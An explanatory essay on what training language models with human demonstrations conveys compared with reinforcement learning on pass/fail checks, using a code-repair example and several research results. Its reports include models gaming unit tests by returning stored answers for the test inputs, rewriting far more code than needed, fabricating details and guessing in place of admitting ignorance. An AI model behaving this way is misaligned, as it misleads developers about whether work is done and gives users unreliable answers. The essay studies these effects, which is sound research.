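# What human demonstrations convey that verifiable rewards leave out

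## Two ways to train a language model: copying examples and passing checks

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it first on a very large body of writing, then on narrower material that makes it useful as an assistant, a programmer or a solver of mathematical problems. This later training has two main methods. Developers can collect examples of work done well, usually by people, and train the model to produce similar text. Or they can have the model attempt the work, check each attempt automatically, and train it to produce more of whatever passes. The second method has become standard for mathematics and code, where automatic checks are easy to create or find. However, these checks only test whether an attempt works, and people usually want more than that from a piece of work.

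*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with an off-by-one error, where a boundary in the code is one step away from where it should be. Changing one line fixes it, but GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines validate the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve, none of which the tests require. The one-line fix and the rewrite pass the same five tests. But a reviewer has only one changed line to read in the fix, while in the rewrite they have to work out how each of the 60 new lines affects the rest of the program.

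### Policies and imitation

Researchers who train a language model with rewards call it a *policy*. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can improve by trial and reward. A policy is a rule that gives each possible output $y$ a probability, given a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The product appears because the model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. For the buggy function, $x$ is the task description and the faulty code, and $y$ is a complete repaired function. The policy assigns some probability to the one-line fix and some to the rewrite, and training changes those probabilities.

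Pretraining, the first and largest stage, already trains the policy to imitate people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to give a high probability to the token that comes next in the training text. People wrote most of that text. Given half a function, a pretrained model will therefore continue it roughly as the programmers in its data would have. It picks up the habits of both careful maintainers and hurried students, and the objective favors neither.

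Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this objective and narrows the data. The developer collects *demonstrations*, examples of the task done by a person (or, in some projects, by another model), and pairs each with its prompt. Training then maximizes the expected log-probability of the demonstrated outputs over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

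The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum, so every token in the demonstration contributes a term. Suppose a demonstration has three tokens and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36 and its logarithm is about −1.0. If the policy gave the last token a probability of only 0.01, the logarithm would be about −5.5. The objective falls steeply whenever the policy gives any token in the demonstration a probability near zero.

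A demonstration of the one-line fix is the whole function with one line changed. The unchanged lines also count in the sum, so the policy scores better for reproducing them, and nobody has to write a rule about leaving working code in place. But the sum has no term for whether the program runs. If the policy gives the demonstrated token 90 percent probability and some alternative 10 percent, the objective is the same whether the alternative is a harmless variable rename or a mistake that breaks the function.

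### Training against a check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies prompts and a *verifier*, a program that decides whether an output is correct. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models, introduced the name and used simple verifiers. For school mathematics problems, a script compared the last number in the model's answer with the answer key. For prompts that constrained the form of the answer, a separate function tested each type of constraint. The model earned a fixed reward if its output passed and zero if it failed.

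Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, write the objective as the expected value of a pass/fail indicator:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\mathbb{1}_{y\equiv y^*}\right]$$

The indicator is 1 if the verifier counts $y$ as equivalent to a known solution $y^*$, and 0 otherwise. Two programs can differ in every line and still count as equivalent because they pass the same tests. The indicator's average is the probability that an output passes, so the objective is the policy's pass rate. The one-line fix and the rewrite both score 1. Damani and colleagues write that the method specifies precisely what success is but leaves open how the policy reaches it.

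A developer can't tell from a pass rate alone how to change a model's millions or billions of parameters. Several algorithms calculate those changes. A common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats a short cycle of steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt.
2. The verifier scores each attempt, giving rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
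3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, $\mu$, from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. The result is the attempt's *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push any token's probability far from its old value in one go.

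If two of eight attempts at the buggy function pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If six passed, the advantages would be about +0.58 and −1.73, so the rarer outcome gets more weight. If the two passing attempts are the one-line fix and the rewrite, both get +1.73. The original version of the algorithm gives every token in an attempt the same advantage and averages over the attempt's length, so a repair's total weight doesn't depend on how long it is.

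A group in which all eight attempts pass is a stranger case. Every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the verifier on that prompt, however much the eight repairs differ in quality. (The standard deviation is zero as well. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which gives the formula for 0/1 rewards, includes a small constant to keep the division stable.)

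One attraction of GRPO is that it uses less memory than an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need the second network. Implementations of GRPO vary. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question and scored them with a trained model instead of a verifier, while Damani and colleagues use groups of eight and skip the division by the standard deviation.

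### The pull toward a reference model

Many versions of the objective contain a second term, the *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

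KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. An output that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference contributes $\log 10$, about 2.3, to the average. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

The penalty matters here because the reference is usually the model after SFT. Damani and colleagues note that when the reference is derived from human demonstrations, the penalty pushes the policy toward human-like output. It is also the only term in the RLVR objective that refers to human text, and developers often drop it. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits it. Damani and colleagues keep it for writing stories, where their models did not train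 stably without it, and leave it out for fixing bugs. Without the penalty, a policy reflects how people work only to the extent that training preserves what was in the starting model.

### Whose outputs the model learns from

SFT and RLVR look like unrelated procedures, but *DeepSeekMath* writes both as cases of one update rule. Leaving out an average over tokens, the direction in which training moves the parameters is

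$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{source}}\left[w(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Following the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes $y$ more probable, and the weight $w$ sets the size and direction of the update. In SFT the source is the set of demonstrations and the weight is always 1. In GRPO the source is the policy itself and the weight depends on the advantage, which can be negative. The methods therefore differ in where the outputs come from and how they are weighted, and a developer can change one without the other. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for example, samples outputs from a model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with a weight of 1.

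Training is *on-policy* when the outputs come from the policy being trained, and *off-policy* when they come from someone or something else. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy. The RLVR runs of Damani and colleagues are strictly on-policy, because the policy writes a batch of attempts, learns from it once, and then discards it. Training can also fall between the two. Lambert and colleagues generated attempts and updated the policy at the same time to save computing time, so their policy learned from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

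This difference limits what each method can teach. On-policy training can only reinforce outputs that the policy already produces sometimes. If the policy never writes the one-line fix, the verifier never scores one, and no update directly makes it more likely. A demonstration can show the policy an output it would almost never produce. But a demonstration contains no information about the policy's own mistakes, whereas training on a failed attempt makes the tokens in that attempt less likely.

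### Checks and human preferences

RLVR grew out of an earlier method in which the reward does come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A *reward model* then learns to give each answer a score $r$ that fits these choices. The usual assumption is that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

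so that a lead of one point means the annotator picks that answer about 73 percent of the time. The policy then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. RLVR keeps this last step and, as Lambert and colleagues describe it, replaces the reward model with a verification function.

A preference label can reflect qualities that a check doesn't measure, but it combines them into a single judgment. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback, in which someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The preferred answer named Cyril Ramaphosa, mentioned that political positions can change and suggested looking at recent sources. The annotator may have preferred it for the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply, and the label would be the same in each case. A verifier that checked for the correct name would have separated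 the two answers for one known reason, but it would have given "Cyril Ramaphosa" alone the same score as the more careful answer.

Where a check exists, laboratories have good reasons to prefer it. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* that a check avoids costly, subjective human labels and makes reward-model training unnecessary. A program can also score new attempts as fast as the policy writes them. Reward models are also less reliable because they are approximations fitted to limited data, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy trained to raise its score may drift into exploiting the reward model's weak spots. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's score to the verifier's and advise against it, because the extra score seemed to introduce noise.

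These are real advantages, but the tests are "objective" only in a limited sense. A person still chose the five tests for the buggy function, and they cover only what that person thought of and could express as code. A policy can exploit a carelessly written test much as it can exploit a reward model. Even a perfect set of tests would describe only what the function must do when it runs, not how a colleague would like to see it repaired.

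### The question

In practice, developers use these methods in sequence. The *Tülu 3* recipe runs SFT first, then training on preferences, and RLVR last. A model that rewrites sixty lines has therefore usually seen a lot of human code, so a lack of human examples is the wrong explanation. The explanation depends on which signals still distinguish a good repair from one that merely works while the last stage is changing the policy.

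If two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ both pass the verifier, they receive equal rewards, so the pass rate gives no grounds for ranking them. One question is what, if anything, makes one output better than the other. A separate question is which training signal carries that information to the policy. The signal could be demonstrations copied token by token, human comparisons of finished outputs, or an additional reward learned from the demonstrations. The KL penalty could also carry the information indirectly.

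## What a pass/fail check leaves undetermined

A verifier sorts every possible output for a prompt into two sets. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, write the accepted set as

$$\mathcal{Y}^+(x) = \{y : R(x,y) = 1\}$$

where $R$ is the verifier's verdict. For a single prompt, the pass rate that RLVR maximizes is the total probability of this set:

$$Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

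A policy's expected score depends only on the total probability it gives to outputs that pass. A policy that always writes the one-line fix scores 1, as does one that always writes the 60-line rewrite, or any mixture of the two. Lochab and colleagues prove that all of these policies maximize the objective. Rejected outputs also all receive the same score, so a repair with one wrong character gets the same zero as an empty file.

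How training affects a quality, such as the smallness of a repair, depends on how that quality relates to passing the check. Attempts with the quality may pass exactly as often as attempts without it. Variable names are usually like this, since no ordinary test depends on whether a loop counter is called `i` or `row`.

A check can also select against a quality it doesn't measure. If small repairs pass less often than rewrites, rewrites make up a larger share of the passing attempts than of all attempts. Training on these results therefore shifts the policy toward rewrites, even though every verdict is correct.

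A pass/fail check may also accept outputs that don't do the task. If five tests check a repaired function, the "repair" could compare its input with the five test inputs and return a stored answer for each. The function would pass and still be broken for every other input. A policy that learns to do this is reward hacking. A sixth test with a new input would catch the stored answers, but no number of extra tests of this kind would catch a working repair that rewrites code unnecessarily.

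### How equal rewards can favor rewriting

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the buggy function. The one-line fix and the rewrite pass, and the other two attempts fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the one-line fix and the rewrite are still scored the same.

The effect on the habit of making small fixes depends on the two failures. If one was a small fix and the other a rewrite, the two habits receive equal total reward. But if both were small fixes that changed the wrong line, small fixes receive +1, −1 and −1, while rewriting receives +1. To the extent that the same parameters govern all small fixes, the update discourages them, even though one of them passed.

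Over many groups this becomes a predictable drift. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy rewrites, and let its log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, be the only thing that training can adjust. Suppose rewrites pass 60 percent of the time and small fixes 50 percent. The expected reward is $J = 0.6p + 0.5(1-p)$, and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(0.6 - 0.5)$$

If the policy rewrites 20 percent of the time, the slope is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. One step of gradient ascent with a learning rate of 1 raises the log-odds of rewriting by 0.016, which increases the probability from 20 percent to about 20.3 percent.

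That push is tiny, but it always points the same way. If the two pass rates stay fixed, the policy rewrites half the time after about 65 unit steps and 80 percent of the time after about 130. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, here about 0.5, would roughly halve those step counts. Over the same period the overall pass rate rises from 52 to 58 percent, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would see a modestly successful run.

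*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a general version of this result for training on human preferences. The change in a behavior depends on its covariance with reward under the starting policy. For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward, where $p$ is the behavior's probability, so the push toward it is close to zero when the policy almost never shows it. This applies to reward hacking too. If a hack always passes and honest repairs pass half the time, the push on the hack's log-odds is only about 0.0005 when the policy tries it once in a thousand attempts, and 0.125 when half the attempts are hacks.

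*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes a policy that mixes several fixed behaviors and learns only their weights. Every behavior whose expected reward is lower than the best one's eventually loses all its weight. A one-point gap in pass rates would then have the same final result as a ten-point gap, just more slowly. In practice the pass rates aren't fixed, because training also teaches the policy to make small fixes that work. If small fixes caught up with rewrites at 60 percent, the drift toward rewrites would stop, and the policy would keep whatever mix of the two it had by then.

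### When the pass rates are equal

When pass rates are equal, the expected update to the log-odds is zero. The policy can still change, because each update uses a small group of attempts. If the rewrites in one group happen to pass more often than usual, the update makes rewriting more likely, and nothing in the reward later reverses that change.

Training on a pass/fail reward also systematically favors correct solutions that the policy already produces more often. Suppose each possible output has its own adjustable score, which the policy converts into a probability. Two repairs always pass, and the policy produces them with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The other 0.6 goes to failures, so the average reward is 0.4. The expected change in an output's score is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the more common repair and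 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the other. Both gain relative to the failures, but the more common repair gains three times as much because the policy samples it three times as often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which an outcome's probability multiplies its own update.

The log-odds calculation has no such loop because it counts failed rewrites against rewriting as a whole. Which description is more accurate depends on how far a model generalizes from one attempt to similar ones.

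Lochab and colleagues simulated a policy with three correct outputs and found that it collapsed onto one of them even when all three started out equally likely. Chance put one output ahead, and the updates widened its lead. The pass/fail reward doesn't favor this collapse, as d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. The collapse results from how the policy learns, and it is hard to reverse because on-policy training can't reinforce a solution that the policy hasn't produced. A solution with a probability of 1 percent appears in about 15 percent of groups of 16 attempts, and one with a probability of 0.1 percent appears in fewer than 2 percent.

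To measure the effect in language models, d'Aliberti and colleagues built tasks with several correct solutions and a verifier that also identifies which one the model found. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task, using each of three algorithms. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct answers to the same prompt were less likely to be different solutions after training. On Python tasks, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so for as few as 22. The experiment doesn't isolate the feedback loop, because some solutions may be easier to get right than others, in which case ordinary selection would also narrow the range.

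### Workers who are paid for what can be measured

Economists studied a similar problem in wages long before language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests didn't cover.

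In the model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. The worker puts effort into the measured task until the cost of a little more equals the pay for it. The unmeasured task earns nothing, but the worker may still do some of it willingly. If the measurement is free of noise, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

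$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. $C_{12}$ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of doing a little more of the other. $C_{22}$ is how much extra unmeasured work raises the cost of doing a little more of it. One more unit of measured work displaces $C_{12}/C_{22}$ units of unmeasured work.

Suppose a unit of either task is worth 1. If each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, the best rate is 0.5, and if it displaces a full unit, the best rate is zero. But the tasks may be complements, as when preparing students for a test makes it easier to teach them to think. If each unit of measured work adds half a unit of unmeasured work, the best rate is 1.5, more than the measured work is worth by itself.

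Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail, which is essential, can't be measured. If effort spent on one takes an equal amount from the other, any bonus for punctuality draws all of the contractor's effort to it. A fixed wage is better if the contractor will do some work without a bonus and is willing to divide that effort between the two as the customer likes.

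The analogy with RLVR is useful, but a policy has no private dislike of effort, so the scarce resource has to be something else. Wang and Huang (2026) use computation in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Their agent divides a fixed computation budget among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent gives an uncovered dimension a weight of $(1-\lambda)w_i$, where $w_i$ is the dimension's value to the developer and $\lambda$ is the share of the agent's behavior that the evaluation drives. A covered dimension gets an additional $\lambda r_i$, where $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation.

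When two qualities matter equally and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split of effort is 50–50. If only one is scored, and $w_i$ and $r_i$ are set to 1, the unscored quality gets about 39 percent of the effort when $\lambda$ is 0.2 and 20 percent when $\lambda$ is 0.5. Wang and Huang prove that agents underinvest in unscored qualities under any evaluation of this kind, a result they call inevitable.

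The result is weaker than it sounds. The proof compares the agent with an ideal one, not with the same model before training, so an unscored quality could improve during training and still fall short of the ideal. The proof also assumes that each quality needs its own share of the budget. A one-line fix takes fewer tokens of code than a rewrite, so restraint may not need a share.

The analogy also fails when the reward stops. A teacher whose bonus ends can go back to teaching the neglected skills, but RLVR changes the policy itself, so a habit of rewriting remains after training ends.

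### Must an unscored quality decline?

The argument that RLVR will erode a quality has four premises: the check doesn't score the quality, maintaining the quality takes resources or competes with success, optimization is strong enough to exploit that tradeoff, and nothing else preserves the quality.

Ordinary unit tests don't measure the style of a repair, but a quality doesn't necessarily decline just because it goes unscored. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models against two learned reward models whose scores barely depended on whether an answer adopted a user's wrong suggestion. After training, the policies followed wrong suggestions about as often as before. Fabrication rates did change. One reward model scored confident details above honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and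 towns in 97 to 100 percent of probes, up from 83 and 95 percent. The other reward model came to score deflection higher, and its policies fabricated in only 17 and 30 percent of probes.

These rewards came from trained models, so the experiment is indirect evidence about RLVR. However, Wang and colleagues also examined public checkpoints from three series of models, including Tülu 3. Structured formatting became more common during preference training and then stayed flat through the final stage, which used verifiable rewards, as one would expect if formatting had little effect on whether an answer passed the checks.

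Showing that qualities the check doesn't measure compete with success is harder. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives a plausible example from models that compare two answers and explain which is better. When the reward depended only on the verdict, accuracy held up but the explanations became vague. They included remarks such as "the code has a logical error" without locating the error. Checking evidence carefully takes work, and doing so correlated only weakly with the reward.

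In program repair, whether tests favor small fixes or rewrites could depend on the model's skill. A model that can't find the fault may pass more often by rewriting the function, while one that can find it has fewer chances to break something if it changes one line. The same tests could therefore select against small fixes early in training and in favor of them later.

The strength of optimization varies too. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) reports that groups in which every attempt passes, which give the policy no training signal, become more common as the policy improves. Even a weak signal can greatly reduce the variety of a model's solutions, though some researchers hold that RLVR changes models little in any case. In one set of runs by d'Aliberti and colleagues, only about 16 percent of updates used groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, yet by the end, the chance that two correct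 answers to a prompt were different solutions was only 0.4 percent.

The KL penalty partly determines whether training preserves a quality that the check doesn't measure. Under the penalty, the ideal policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, failures disappear and the passing outputs keep their original proportions. In the drift example, rewrites account for 12 of every 52 passing attempts, so the ideal policy rewrites about 23 percent of the time, only slightly more than the original 20 percent.

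That policy has learned to write only small fixes that pass. If training could change only how often the policy rewrites, and not how well it does either kind of repair, the optimal policy with $\beta$ at 0.01 would rewrite more than 99.9 percent of the time. The penalty preserves small fixes well only if the policy can learn to make them pass.

### Hidden costs and measurement artifacts

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that reports of RLVR's success leave out an "RLVR tax". It includes overconfident answers, weaker instruction following, and greater safety and privacy risks from long written reasoning. They still consider the method effective for tasks with reliable checks. But they want developers to report how often a model declines to answer and how well its confidence matches its accuracy,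 and to compare models using the same number of attempts for each.

On a set of factual questions, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a related model trained with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was nearly the same, at 17.4 and 17.1 percent. This is consistent with a check that discourages admitting ignorance. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn zero, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns more on average than an honest refusal.

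Yet the same table makes it hard to blame RLVR alone. A third version of the model, trained by SFT on reasoning examples, left only 76 questions unanswered. Those examples came from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so the model may have learned by imitation a habit that reinforcement learning produced. R1 also answered more questions than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, and it was more accurate on the shared ones (34.6 against 27.5 percent), with better-calibrated confidence. Tu and colleagues say that the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR.

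Some reported losses of variety are partly due to how variety is measured. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small model on school mathematics, using GRPO in some runs and fine-tuning on its own shortest correct solutions in others. The number of different answers per problem fell under GRPO and rose under fine-tuning. But each problem has one right answer, so a more accurate model will give fewer different answers. When the researchers compared equal numbers of wrong answers, the gap in variety shrank to between 2 and 3 percent, so most of the apparent loss came from improved accuracy. However, the wording of the GRPO-trained model's correct solutions was still about 14 percent less varied after they adjusted for length.

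Pass@k is a common measure of the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Researchers often read a fall in pass@k at large $k$ as a sign that the model has lost ways of solving problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows that a fall in pass@256 can hide gains, because the figure combines problems the model has learned to solve with those it no longer can.

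Measures of variety that compare wording can also miss a loss of whole approaches, because a model can phrase the same method in many ways. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) counted distinct approaches and found fewer in every RLVR-trained model than in its base model, even when the training method was meant to preserve variety.

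## What a human demonstration contains

The buggy function paired with a programmer's one-line fix shows a way to pass the five tests, and also which of several possible fixes the programmer chose. The programmer moved the boundary by one, but could have rewritten the function or corrected its result afterwards.

The pair also shows what the programmer left alone. Suppose 39 of the function's 40 lines are the same before and after, including some with clumsy names or an awkward loop. The finished program alone wouldn't show that the programmer had left those lines unchanged. An unchanged line is still weak evidence, since the programmer may have approved of it or may never have looked at it.

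A single demonstration can't show whether a manner of working is usual. Damani and colleagues describe the qualities of human text as a consistent pattern across many examples, and SFT can teach a model how often each manner occurs. If 90 percent of the demonstrated repairs are small fixes and 10 percent are rewrites, the best possible policy under the SFT objective makes small fixes 90 percent of the time. Its expected log-probability for the demonstrated manner is about −0.33, compared with −0.69 for a policy that splits evenly and minus infinity for one that never rewrites. Capturing rare habits takes a lot of data, because a random sample of 100 repairs has about a 37 percent chance of missing a habit that appears in 1 percent of repairs.

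### Finished work and records of work

The repaired function doesn't show how the programmer found the fault. They may have run the failing test, printed a few values and suspected a different function for ten minutes. A recording of the session would show the order of these steps, including the ones that didn't help. Most demonstrations don't include one. The 22,000 bug-fixing examples that Damani and colleagues used for training come from programming contest submissions and contain only the final code.

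*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes human writing as the compressed result of a thought process that usually goes unrecorded. To restore some of that process, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini guess the reasoning and background knowledge behind each passage of a set of mathematical web pages, then trained a small model on the pages with these guesses inserted. It solved 25.4 percent of the competition problems in MATH, compared with 5.7 percent for a model trained on the raw pages. However, a third model, trained on paraphrases of the pages in a step-by-step style, solved 19.4 percent. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the text more explicit, whether or not the inserted thoughts resemble what the writers were thinking.

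Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the value of the record more directly in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, though a model wrote their demonstrations. They collected 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems. Each contained long reasoning, with reconsiderations and dead ends, followed by a clean final solution. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on altered versions of this set.

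| Training data | Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 56.7 |
| Full reasoning and final solution | 66.3 |
| Final solution only | 49.5 |
| Reasoning steps in shuffled order | 56.1 |
| Reasoning that reached a wrong answer | 63.1 |

Li and colleagues found that training a model on final solutions alone left it worse than before, even though each solution came with a step-by-step explanation. Shuffling the reasoning steps erased the gain from training on the full reasoning, while reasoning that ended in a wrong answer preserved most of it. The order of the steps seems to have mattered more than whether the final answer was correct. The content still mattered, since accuracy fell to 2.7 percent when they replaced every digit with a random one.

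These results concern accuracy, not how the work is done, and human records would have more gaps. A language model has to write out its intermediate steps to use them later as text, but a programmer can do much of the work in their head and couldn't put some of what they know into words if asked.

### Counting the information

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* compares training signals by how surprising they are to the model. An event to which the model gave probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, so a token with a probability of one half carries 1 bit. A pass/fail result carries, on average,

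$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where $p$ is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 5 percent, a pass is surprising and carries 4.3 bits. But 19 of 20 attempts fail, and each failure carries only 0.07 bits, so the average is about 0.29. At 50 percent the average reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

A demonstration can carry far more information than a pass/fail result. If a new program is 500 tokens long and the policy gives each token a probability of one half, reading it gives the policy up to 500 bits. At a 5 percent pass rate, the policy would need more than 1,700 attempts to get as much from the verifier. The gap per token is even wider. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model late in pretraining can gain about 3 bits from each token it reads. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning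 to get one pass/fail result gains at most 0.0001 bits per token.

Ord warns that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more valuable than others. The exact wording of a hasty online comment contains a lot of information that nobody needs. So do most of the 500 bits in the new program, which specify variable names, the phrasing of code comments and the arbitrary order of functions.

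In a demonstration of a one-line fix, the lines copied from the old code carry almost no information, because they are easy to predict once the policy is copying. The choice to make a small fix can still be informative. If the policy makes small fixes 20 percent of the time, that choice carries 2.3 bits, about as much as eight pass/fail verdicts at a 5 percent pass rate. If small fixes and rewrites pass equally often, those verdicts carry no information about which one people prefer.

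In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that a verifier's reward is useful even though it carries few bits of information. When a policy makes many attempts, the features that help it pass keep appearing with high rewards, while the effects of other features tend to cancel out. A demonstration doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model trained to copy it has to absorb irrelevant detail along with useful structure. To test this, they trained a model of about 7.6 billion parameters by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 76 to 91 percent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but only to 83 percent with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of the same 13 numbers. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge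 gives a similar explanation for why a few dozen steps of reinforcement learning can help so much. The reward measures what the developer wants, while most of what the model learns by predicting tokens has little to do with the task.

The argument is persuasive if "irrelevant" means irrelevant to the check. By that standard, how small a repair is counts as noise, just like the spacing around an equals sign. But some of these details matter to a developer who cares how a repair looks to a reviewer, and nothing in the demonstration indicates which ones.

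Even on accuracy alone, training with a verifier doesn't always help more than training on demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026) ran a small controlled comparison in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*. In a pilot, training on 1,200 correct demonstrations brought accuracy on the harder problems to 78.5 percent, while 15 steps of GRPO on the untrained model left it unchanged at about 31 percent. In the full study, adding 60 steps of GRPO after SFT raised accuracy by 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of problem, too little to distinguish from zero, and by 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the errors that remained after SFT were the same in every attempt, which probably left the model little to learn from during GRPO.

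### How much models owe to imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, by which he means pretraining and SFT. He bases part of his case on the counts above. He writes that even if RLVR uses half of the computation, it might supply only 0.01 percent of the information. In his invented example, imitation raises the chance of completing a task from almost zero to 0.1 percent, a gain of 322 bits. RLVR then raises it to 90 percent, a gain of 10 bits.

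Byrnes also points to the reasoning that models write before they answer. A reward for the answer alone doesn't require this reasoning to be readable, so long training on such rewards should make it drift away from ordinary language. Most of it is still fairly easy to follow, which suggests to Byrnes that RLVR hasn't yet changed the models very much. He accepts that RLVR matters in practice, because raising a model's success rate from 0.1 percent to 90 percent makes it useful.

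If Byrnes is right, a trained model should contain many human habits. It is harder to say whether the model still acts on a given habit, because a few bits of information may control much of its behavior. Pretraining teaches a model countless facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, and hardly any of them affect how it goes about a task. Its goals and general way of reasoning might take very little information to specify and still affect nearly everything it does. Byrnes agrees with much of this argument but adds that pretraining teaches goals too. For example, a model that has only learned to predict text may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat.

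How much a model's weights change is also a poor measure of influence. Byrnes suggests that, at similar learning rates, RLVR would account for about 0.01 percent of the weight change as well. But Millidge notes that slightly changing a large model's parameters can greatly change its behavior, and the 26-byte update is an extreme example.

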